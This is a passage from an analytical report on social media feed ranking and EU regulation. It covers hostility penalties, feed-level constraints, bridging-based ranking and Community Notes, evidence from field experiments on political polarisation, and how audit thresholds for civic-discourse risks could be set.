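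GPT-4's ratings matched the researchers' well on the totals but poorly on the rarest parts. The researchers gave 99% of the test posts a 1 for support for undemocratic practices, but GPT-4 agreed with them on only 72.5% of the posts. A program that always answered 1 would have agreed on 99%. This may be because the prompt asked for a 2 if a post contained partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if it supported no undemocratic practice. Newer models are much better at following instructions, but a model that followed this prompt faithfully would still give Post A points for being angry. That would conflict with the European Board for Digital Services' view that adversarial debate is not in itself a risk.

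Later rankers leave more of the choice open. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use a language model to label which basic human values a post expresses, and then compute:

score = sum over all values of (weight of the value × how strongly the post expresses it)

The system can learn the weights from a user's behaviour, or the user can set them. This avoids applying one company's idea of democracy to everyone's feed, but the ranking then protects civic discourse only as far as each user wants.

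### Limits on the whole feed

A constraint applies to a set of posts instead of each post separately. For example, a platform could choose the posts with the highest total engagement score, on condition that their average hostility stays at or below a limit. Suppose the toy feed has room for only two of its three posts:

| Posts shown | Total engagement score | Average hostility |
| --- | --- | --- |
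| Attack and explainer | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Attack and photo | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Explainer and photo | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Without a limit, the platform shows the attack and the council explainer. With a limit of 0.42, it shows the attack and the photo, because dropping the explainer, a slightly hostile post with a modest score, meets the limit with the smallest loss of total score. No penalty could produce this pair, because a penalty strong enough to put the photo ahead of the explainer would already have removed the attack. A limit removes the attack only if it is below 0.40.

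*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) gives general formulas for such rules, in which a measured quantity c must not exceed a limit ε, and describes two ways to enforce them. Engineers can add the constraint to the model's training with a weight λ, which has the same weakness as k, since someone has to choose it and the result may still break the limit. Or they can replace the model's output with the nearest one that satisfies the rule, which in a feed would mean swapping posts until the average is low enough.

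Basir's formulas with specific metrics come from areas such as medical triage and lending, where a limit might apply to the difference in error rates between two groups. For a city's civic-information feed, he calls for diversity constraints but doesn't specify one. A specification for a feed should also state what the platform does when every available post exceeds a limit, as might happen after a bitter election debate. The platform would have to show fewer posts, fetch older ones or break the rule.

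A minimum share for one type of post can offset the damage that other ranking rules do. One algorithm in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* kept at least 15% of the posts in each request civic, meaning that they dealt with political or social issues. That is six posts in a feed of 40. A platform that penalised hostility could use such a minimum to avoid replacing political posts with non-political ones. However, the minimum does not improve the quality of civic posts, and six attacks on rival parties would meet it.

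### Caps on repetition

Repetition is mostly a worry for mental well-being, but one party's videos can also fill a feed. A hard cap allows at most n posts on a theme in any m consecutive posts. A soft cap discounts each repeat:

new score = score × dⁿ

Here n is the number of posts on the same theme, or by the same author, already placed higher in the feed, and d is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose whoever posted the attack in the toy feed posts a second one, with a score of 0.58. With d = 0.5, its score falls to 0.29, below the explainer and the photo. The original attack keeps its 0.60 and stays first, so the cap prevents attacks from filling the feed but does not affect the top of it.

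A hard cap can fail through careless wording. A ban on consecutive depression videos, for example, would still allow a feed that alternated between depression and cats, so half of the videos could be about depression. A cap of two in any ten would limit the share to 20%. But if the count restarted every time the user opened the app, someone who watched five videos at a time could still get two depression videos in every five, or 40%.

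The unit a cap counts matters as much as the number it allows. If the platform counts by author, ten accounts that push the same message can all appear in the feed. If it counts by theme, it needs accurate labels, and ISD's researchers found political videos on TikTok that lacked them. A cap by theme would also restrict news about a flood or a close election when people have good reason to want a lot of it. A cap by source would not, so it is safer for civic discourse. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* capped the posts it added at one per source in each request.

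Platforms have some reason of their own to limit repetition. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that a monotonous feed may hold attention at first but make the platform less enjoyable over time.

### Surveys and explicit choices

All these methods leave the original value model in place and correct its output. A platform could instead change what the model predicts.

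Clicks and replies are convenient but often poor evidence of what people want. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Moehring and colleagues quote this and propose relying more on signals that are deliberate, take effort, state a preference openly and have a clear meaning. An answer to the question "Is this item worth your time?" has a clearer meaning than a reply, because people reply both to posts they like and to posts they hate.

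No platform can ask everyone about everything, so it surveys some users about some posts, trains a model on the answers, and predicts how everyone else would have answered. The prediction can enter the value model like any other:

new score = engagement score + s × probability that the user would call the post worth their time

Suppose that probability is 0.2 for the attack, 0.5 for the explainer and 0.4 for the photo. At s = 1, the scores are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.75. The explainer could not rank first at any reply weight, but now it does once s exceeds about 0.67.

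The people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see the attack and only 100 of them think it was worth their time. If half of those 100 answer the survey but only 5% of the others do, the platform collects 50 positive answers and 45 negative ones. The attack's approval appears to be 53% when it is really 10%. The platform can correct for this if it knows which kinds of users tend to answer, but not if answering depends on how strongly they feel about the post.

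According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a follow-up to *Better Feeds*, companies often use surveys to gauge general sentiment but not to rank posts directly, because answers are inconsistent and frequent questions annoy people. Pinterest, a partial exception, asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and uses the answers to evaluate new ranking models before launch.

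Some people who want to rank partly on other signals also defend engagement. In *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a conversation published by Tech Policy Press, the researcher Jonathan Stray said that engagement ranking keeps users coming back and that someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the product. This is a fair point about the product as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular post was worth seeing.

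When users choose topics or mute words in their settings, a platform doesn't have to predict what they want. But few people use these settings, and Moehring and colleagues cite research suggesting that the settings often have little or no effect on the feed. *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* quotes the Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill, which would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make recommendations consistent with the preferences users express. An auditor could test this fairly easily by muting a topic on a set of accounts and counting how many posts about it still appear.

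### Bridging-based ranking

Users may themselves like content that attacks the other side. Bridging-based ranking promotes content that people who usually disagree both approve of. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines its goal as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. The goal is not to eliminate conflict or move everyone to the political centre.

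To rank this way, a platform first needs a map of who tends to disagree with whom. It can infer one from follows, likes and votes. It then needs a signal that a post crosses the divide. The signal that Ovadya and Thorburn consider most promising is diverse approval, and its simplest form takes the lower of two approval rates:

bridging score = the smaller of approval in group 1 and approval in group 2

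Suppose a town has two parties. The table adds two posts to the toy feed. Post D complains that the town hall has no wheelchair ramp, and Post E blames a small immigrant community for litter.

| Post | Party 1 supporters who approve | Party 2 supporters who approve | Average | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: attack on Party 2 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| B: explainer on a council vote | 40% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
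| C: holiday photo | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D: complaint about the missing ramp | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| E: blaming immigrants for litter | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

Ranking by average approval would put the attack ahead of the explainer, whereas the bridging score puts it last, as intended. The rest of the column illustrates most of the objections to bridging.

Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that bridging, which ranks posts by diverse approval, may reward shallow content such as cat memes. Such content does well because nobody minds it. The effect on politics could be serious. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the top-ranked sources, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest that bridging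 may have to work within each topic, so that a post about immigration competes only with other posts about immigration.

The ramp complaint scores badly for another reason. Suppose 5% of each party's supporters are disabled and 80% of them approve of the post, while only 15% of everyone else does. Then about 18% of each party's supporters approve. Nobody opposes the ramp, but neither party has enough disabled supporters to lift the score. Ranking within topics would not necessarily help, because the post would still have to compete with complaints that affect more people. In an article for Nieman Lab, Thorburn and Ovadya themselves ask whether bridging might amplify mainstream views at the expense of minority ones.

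The litter post beats the explainer because supporters of both parties share a prejudice. Ovadya and Thorburn also discuss this case and conclude that a platform may need extra constraints on what it bridges. They report that some scholars see destructive conflict as a driver of social change. A protest movement often begins with demands that most people in every party dislike, and a bridging feed would make the movement harder to find.

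Community Notes, the feature through which X users add context to misleading posts, shows how a more refined version behaves. It publishes a note only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Roughly, the model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Suppose 90 raters on one side give a note 0.9 on average, and 10 raters on the other side give it 0.1. The plain average is 0.82. The model can attribute the gap between the sides to viewpoint, which leaves a helpfulness score of about 0.5. A note that both sides rate at 0.7 keeps the full 0.7 and ranks higher, so the larger side can't simply outvote the smaller one.

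*Two Fault Lines* (2026) breaks the results down by topic. X published 27.2% of the notes about scams, but 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Notes on elections also had viewpoint scores almost twice as far from the centre, on average, as notes on scams. Some of the difference may come from worse notes on political subjects. Still, this kind of ranking seems to let through the smallest share of notes on the subjects that matter most to civic discourse.

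There is also evidence for bridging. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more respectful language. This correlation makes it plausible that ranking by diverse approval would improve debate, though it doesn't prove it. In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that bridging could make corrections of false claims more effective by selecting those that appeal even to people inclined to believe the claims.

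A platform can limit the problem of bland content by applying bridging only to political posts. The algorithm with the 15% floor did this by replacing every civic post with one that was both civic and bridging. A language model predicted whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Nobody systematically validated these predictions, so the experiment can test the algorithm's effects but not whether its posts appealed to both sides.

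The United States is also an easy case because it has only two main parties. In a country with six parties, ranking posts by the lowest of six approval rates would let the supporters of any one party push a post down. Leaving out the smallest parties would solve that problem, but the ranking would then ignore their voters. Someone has to choose which divides the ranking should bridge, and that choice is as political as the choice of viewpoints in a diversity metric.

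Some systems that people describe as bridging don't use diverse approval. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* gives the example of the video platform Dailymotion, which re-ranks its feed to include strong or different opinions on topics the user likes. This exposes people to disagreement without checking whether both sides approve, and Ovadya and Thorburn warn that such indiscriminate exposure may make relations worse. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform that *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* also cites, does use diverse approval.

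*Community by Design* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, classifying posts as bridging or divisive and matching each divisive post with balancing content from other parts of the community. Post A would remain in the feed, but the user would also see something from the party it attacks. This treats protest and minority claims better than a pure bridging score does. It is unclear whether it would calm anyone down, because it too relies on exposure to the other side.

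Rewarding a quality in the ranking also changes how people behave. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that if a platform promotes curiosity and compassion, people could post sarcastic questions or pair cruel remarks with staged empathetic replies.

### Long-term user value

In a proposal from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to optimise for "long-term user value", meaning results that match what users want when they think ahead and not just what they do on impulse. This objective avoids deciding what good debate looks like. They borrow the analogy of a party host who refills the bowl after a guest eats all the crisps, although the guest had been hoping to eat better.

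Their report doesn't give a formula. It treats preferences that users set themselves as the best evidence. If a platform lacks these, it can use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions based on either. It could also convene a small group of users to deliberate about what the feed should do. Widespread regret or loss of control among users would be a sign that the platform had failed.

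Under the proposal, every platform would offer at least one feed optimised for long-term value, and that feed would be the default outside the United States. Minors everywhere would get it by default, or a non-personalised feed if the platform had too little information about what benefits them. Platforms would also have to disclose how they measure long-term value and which metrics they use to judge their own product teams. They would have to run holdout experiments lasting at least a year.

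This remedy differs from the option without profiling that Article 38 of the DSA requires. Moehring and colleagues think that people rarely use such options, which in practice are often newest-first or non-personalised feeds. But a feed that predicts each user's survey answers from past behaviour would itself profile users, so a platform in the EU would probably have to offer it in addition to the Article 38 option.

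The weak point is how much freedom the platform keeps. In one passage, the report accepts daily active use over time as a possible measure of long-term value. Instagram already treats daily active users as a core metric, so Meta could relabel it as long-term value and change very little. Another passage requires evidence of desires that users have expressed, and a binding rule would need that stricter wording.

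The proposed disclosure of weights has a similar gap. To protect trade secrets, platforms would report only which quarter of the range each weight falls in. In the toy feed, the attack ranks first with a reply weight of 10 and the photo ranks first with a reply weight of 3, but both weights could fall in the top quarter. An auditor could see that replies count for more than likes but could not reconstruct the order of posts.

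### Users' interests and public debate

Moehring and colleagues say their guidance is "agnostic" about which individual or systemic harms it would reduce. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) links engagement-driven design to several risks that the DSA covers, including illegal content, threats to fundamental rights and overuse by minors. Ranking for long-term value would plausibly help with overuse, because a teenager who scrolls until 3 a.m. suffers the harm personally, can regret it the next day, and can say so in a survey.

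Harm to civic discourse often falls on people other than those who see a post. Suppose a thousand people read a hostile post about a councillor, and most of them honestly say in a survey, after reflection, that it was worth their time. The councillor then stops posting about politics. The survey misses this harm because nobody asked the councillor, or the voters who will no longer hear from her. Predicting readers' answers more accurately would not correct this.

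People may also want, on reflection, a feed that agrees with them. Researchers found signs of this when they reordered Twitter feeds by users' stated preferences. Such a feed would be acceptable under Helberger's liberal model of democracy but not under her deliberative model.

Changing the question might narrow the gap. Facebook has asked users whether a post was "good for the world", which invites them to answer as citizens. But party supporters may still think that attacks on their rivals are good for the world. A platform could combine the two approaches by predicting each political group's answers separately and using the lower figure, although it would then have the same problem with minority claims as bridging.

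Ranking by long-term user value is probably better for most users than ranking by clicks, and it would remove many posts that people regret seeing. But a platform could satisfy all its users and still drive councillors out of the debate. To deal with that risk, the platform would need a separate term or constraint in its ranking, based on evidence from the people harmed.

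## What experiments with changed feeds show about political effects

A new ranking might change what people see, what they think, or how public debate works, and each effect needs its own evidence. A platform that adds a penalty for hostile posts can check its logs to confirm that users saw fewer of them. But the DSA is concerned with civic discourse, and people who see fewer hostile posts don't necessarily become less hostile. There is strong evidence that rankings change what people see and mixed evidence that they change attitudes. None of the main experiments directly tested whether a ranking changes public debate.

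Most of the evidence comes from five field experiments. The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the oldest with Meta during the 2020 US election (Princeton University, 2023). In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts up or down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises their *Nature* paper.

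| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Participants | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | From ranked to newest first | 23,000 and 21,000 | Three months |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranked or newest first, from either starting point | 4,965 | Seven weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile partisan posts moved down or up | 1,256 | One week, after three days without changes |
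| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to six months |
| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky, 2024 | Ranked for engagement, newest first, or with less weight on extreme users | 2,000 | Eight weeks |

All five experiments assigned people in the United States to feeds at random. Only Guess and colleagues had a platform's help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such partnerships as rare and highly selective. Piccardi and colleagues and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge instead used browser extensions, which reorder a feed before it appears on screen. These extensions work only on computers, though most people use social media mainly on their phones.

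### What people saw

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to score political posts on an eight-part scale of anti-democratic attitudes adapted by Jia and colleagues. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. According to the study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before their feeds were changed. Moving the posts down the feed cut exposure to them by 91.2% compared with the control group. In a parallel experiment, adding hostile posts from other participants' feeds raised exposure by 23.1%.

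X's own ranking also changes the mix of posts considerably. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in the ranked feed and in the newest-first feed. In the ranked feed, posts by news organisations were 58% less common, posts by political activists were 27% more common, conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts were 3% more common.

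On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed showed people more moral outrage and more politics than the newest-first feed did. Northwestern University puts the increase at roughly 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, gives 57.3% for political posts after the election. Brady's team wrote the engagement-based ranking to imitate those of the large platforms, so the figures are only indirect evidence about those platforms' own feeds.

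The feed that reduced the influence of extreme users contained fewer toxic posts than the engagement-based feed. The two university descriptions differ on how it did this. According to Northwestern, the ranking also directly made toxic posts less likely to appear, but according to Kellogg Insight, it only limited accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. This matters for a specification because, if limiting those accounts was enough, a platform could reduce toxic content without a hostility classifier and its errors.

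George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarises the results of the 2020 experiment. People with the newest-first feed saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. A regulator would have judged the Facebook change a success or a failure depending on whether it tracked only incivility or only untrustworthy content.

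The Prosocial Ranking Challenge leaves its figures on toxic and political posts to a companion paper. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how large a change in the feed produced the effects on attitudes.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of Facebook's ranked feed than of the newest-first feed. They concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as growing polarisation. But during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking as emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed, and Guess and colleagues did not report them in the paper.

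Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in *Science*, which had published the original study. The letter appeared on 26 September 2024, according to Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

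For example, suppose untrustworthy content made up 10% of the newest-first feed and 5.9% of the ranked feed, and the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment. Without those changes, the ranked feed's share would have been about 7.8%, which is 22% lower than the newest-first feed's share instead of 41% lower.

The real correction could be larger or smaller because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, their periods don't match exactly, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is fair, but readers couldn't learn from it that the ranking had changed during the study.

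Bagchi and colleagues showed that the control group in the Facebook experiment had an unusually cautious feed, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month. They did not show that Facebook's ranking polarises people. They also note that a company could temporarily improve its algorithm if it knew researchers were studying it. If a regulator required an experiment, the company would have to keep a dated record of every ranking change in both groups.

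### What people thought

Most of these studies measured affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party and its supporters. Participants typically rated their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

After a week with fewer hostile posts, participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment rated the other side 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). After a week with more hostile posts, they rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects were in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so together they are good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility. Participants who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness in surveys shown in the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

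The larger change to the feed did not produce a proportionally larger effect. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile in an unchanged feed. On these averages, moving hostile posts down removed about 15 a day and moving them up added about 4, but the effects were similar in size. A platform therefore can't assume that halving the number of hostile posts would bring half the benefit.

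*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found a smaller effect over a longer period. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by an average of 1.5 degrees across the five rankings. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees, which measures only feelings about the other party. On an index that also included questions about friendship across party lines, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

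That result is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The experiment found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, news knowledge or well-being.

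Two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects on their own. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. Another, which added news from a range of credible sources, up to 15% of the feed, reduced it by 0.044. Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones did not have a significant effect, and neither did ranking posts by predicted approval from both parties, which was the closest of the five to bridging as Ovadya and Thorburn define it.

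People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Averaged over all the rankings, they spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Changes this small undermine the claim that less divisive feeds must greatly reduce platform use.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so these losses probably don't explain the result. But the losses make it harder to generalise the result to people who wouldn't keep such an extension.

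Both teams compare their results with the long-term rise in American polarisation and find that the effects equal two and a half to three years of that rise. This comparison makes the effects sound bigger than they are. A change of 2 degrees on a 100-degree survey scale is small, and in the one-week experiment nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the following day.

Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions about policy and current events, but none on affective polarisation or party allegiance. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people whose feed changed and people who stayed on their original feed.

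| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to newest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Views Ukraine's President Zelensky unfavourably | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

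A shift towards conservative opinions does not in itself damage civic discourse. People may change their minds because of a good argument, and a regulator who treated a move to the right as harm would be taking sides. The finding matters more if the harm is defined as unequal amplification of political actors, because the company's ranking helped produce the shift. The loss of news is a separate concern. Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, considers it particularly problematic that the ranked feed showed people less content that journalists had checked.

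The Bluesky experiment measured what people believed about others. Users with the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They were also worse at judging whether others found toxic posts acceptable, but the two university accounts contradict each other about the direction of the error. Northwestern University reports that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated how tolerant others were.

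### Why the results differ

The 2020 experiment found no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related trials with Meta that also failed to reduce polarisation. One showed people less content from like-minded sources, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. These results don't establish that ranking has no effect on politics, because switching an algorithm off doesn't necessarily reverse the effects of switching it on.

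Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use the example of a language-learning app to explain the problem. If long-time users stop using the app for a week, they will still speak the language about as well as before, but this doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. This dependence of a system's state on its history is called hysteresis. Most people in the 2020 experiment had presumably used ranked feeds for years, so three months without one could not show the effects of those years.

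The X experiment is the best evidence that this matters, because it tested both directions at the same time. Combining all the questions on policy and current events, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to the ranked feed moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching away from it moved them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second comparison included more than three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the missing reversal.

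The accounts that people follow offer a plausible explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Their newest-first feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who returned to the newest-first setting would therefore keep seeing much of what the algorithm had introduced. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) provides separate evidence that followed accounts can influence opinions. In that experiment, young American adults given incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators moved left on policy.

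The X comparison has a weakness, because the researchers randomised which feed people used during the study but not which feed they had used before. The 24% who had started with newest-first order were slightly older and better educated, and had deliberately avoided the default. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results, but it can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a desire for control. This makes the explanation for the asymmetry less certain, though the asymmetry itself is well established.

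Any rule that relies on an opt-out has a problem, because someone who switches to Article 38's non-profiling option after years on a ranked feed may still follow the accounts that the ranking recommended. A specification that aimed to limit political amplification would also have to cover recommendations of accounts to follow.

The type of change probably also matters. Replacing a whole ranking alters many kinds of content at once. On Facebook, newest-first order reduced incivility but increased political content, and these changes might have had opposite effects on polarisation that cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved one narrow category of posts, chosen because a theory linked it to hostility, and found an effect on the outcome the theory predicted.

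According to Möller, media often affect which issues people consider important but rarely affect their values or party identification. The X experiment fits this pattern, since it changed policy priorities but not partisanship.

The effect of an experiment's length is harder to isolate, because the longer trials also used different rankings and platforms. Over several months, an effect could build up through repetition, fade as people adapt, or even reverse. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people who quit smoking would be irritable and heavier after two weeks, so the results of a study that ended then might suggest that smoking was good for them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's final survey came after at least three months of altered feeds, which its researchers consider long enough for users to adjust. It is therefore better evidence of how a permanent change would affect individual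 users than a one-week trial is.

### From individual users to public debate

Civic discourse includes users' participation as well as their attitudes. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of posts and replies. These results make a large, immediate effect on participants' own contributions unlikely, but they can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

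As in Huszár and colleagues' Twitter experiment, everyone outside the study keeps writing posts for the old ranking. If the whole platform stopped rewarding hostile posts, some politicians and activists might write differently, which would change what other people read and answer.

Such indirect effects can be large. In one experiment, Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this directly produced about 60,000 additional votes and another 280,000 as it spread through friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

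Indirect effects can add to a ranking change's direct effect or work against it. Suppose a new ranking directly makes people write 10% fewer hostile posts, and every 10% drop in hostility on the platform leads them to cut their hostile posts by another 2%. The total reduction is 10 + 2 + 0.4 and so on, or 12.5%. If hostile accounts instead respond to every 10% drop by posting enough to recover 4 percentage points, the total reduction settles at about 7%. A test on a tiny share of users would measure roughly 10% in both cases.

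The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect than its experiment did, because creators would adapt and less polarised users would share less polarising posts. That is plausible, and the experiment also didn't cover phone use, which suggests that it underestimated the effect. But it didn't measure how creators or other users would respond, so a platform can't count the expected improvement as evidence that a mitigation measure works.

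Experiments can also underestimate the effect of a changed feed because the treatment and control groups are in contact. An ordinary randomised experiment assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Social networks violate this assumption, since a calmer user in the treatment group may write calmer posts that the control group then reads, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

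Bias can also make a rule look more effective than it is. In the proposed experiment on women councillors, the new rule would apply to half of the women. Hostile users who no longer see those women's posts may see more posts by the other half and abuse them instead. Abuse would then fall in one group and rise in the other, so the rule would look effective even if the total amount of abuse stayed the same.

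Assigning whole regions to one rule or the other would reduce this problem, because people mostly argue with councillors from their own area. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly recommend larger units of analysis and recruiting connected parts of a network. But 40 regions provide far fewer independent comparisons than 400 councillors. Researchers can also study group outcomes in artificial settings, such as the controlled online experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, but these settings leave out the politicians, journalists and activists whose behaviour matters most.

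The councillor experiment would at least measure the harm to the people under attack. All five large experiments changed what readers saw and then studied those readers. None tested whether the people under attack posted more freely afterwards.

### Applying the results in Europe

The American studies mostly measure how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other. A country with six parties has 15 pairs of parties, and a ranking change could improve relations within one pair and damage them in another. An average over all the pairs might then show no effect. Researchers running a European experiment would therefore have to ask participants about each party separately and decide beforehand which relationships matter.

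The scoring would need to change too. One of the eight attitudes on Piccardi and colleagues' scale is opposition to cooperation between parties, and posts expressing it were among those that best predicted colder feelings. In Germany, the mainstream parties have long refused to govern with the AfD. A classifier built for the United States could label a post defending that refusal as anti-democratic, although the person who wrote it might be trying to defend democracy.

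Möller thinks two of the findings from X would also hold in Germany, namely that content affects which issues people consider important and that it doesn't change affective polarisation. She is more cautious about the conservative shift. Only 5% of people in Germany use X for news, and researchers would first have to find out whether the ranking favours conservative content there.

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examined what users would see if they followed comparable leading politicians from every party in the federal parliament. It found more content from the AfD than from any other party in X's default feed. High engagement explained some of the difference, and unknown factors related to party explained some of the rest. The study measured only exposure, and a similar imbalance in the feed need not change opinions by the same amount in Germany as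 in the United States. In the American experiment, the ranked feed seems to have influenced mainly Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Nobody knows which German voters, if any, would respond in the same way.

Repeating the experiments in Europe would be feasible for a platform. Piccardi and colleagues planned for a sample of at least 600 people, enough to detect a difference of about 2 degrees in feelings towards one party. Running the same test in each of the 27 member states would require about 16,000 people in total, or roughly one in 7,000 of X's monthly users in the EU. Unlike researchers with a browser extension, X could also include people who use the service on their phones.

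## Setting thresholds and auditing whether they are met

A platform could run such an experiment, find that a new ranking makes users slightly more hostile, and still not know whether it has broken a rule. The DSA does not specify how large an effect is acceptable or how certain an auditor must be before reporting a breach. In practice, platforms supply their own benchmarks, and the auditors they hire check compliance against them.

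### From a metric to a requirement

Suppose a regulator wants to limit abuse of local politicians in a home feed. An auditor can give a pass or a fail only after someone has settled six things:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Share of views of posts about local politicians that go to abusive posts, corrected for classifier error |
| Population | Adult users in each member state, with separate figures for posts about women and men |
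| Period | Each calendar month |
| Baseline | The previous ranking, which a random 1% of users still receive |
| Tolerance | At most 10% above the baseline, with a 5% risk of failing a platform that complies |
| Consequence | The platform restores the previous ranking within a week and informs the Commission |

The population over which a rate is measured matters because an average can hide harm to the people a rule is meant to protect. If abusive posts receive 1% of the views of posts about male councillors and 5% of the views of posts about female councillors, and posts about women receive a quarter of all these views, the overall rate is 2%. A platform could then meet a 2% limit even though the rate for women was five times the rate for men. Users of the decision-tree tool by Sekwenz and colleagues therefore have to specify an explicit threshold for each category of risk and, where relevant,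 for each vulnerable group.

The limit itself can take three forms. It can be absolute, relative to a baseline, or a required improvement on the previous year. Here is how one platform would fare over three years:

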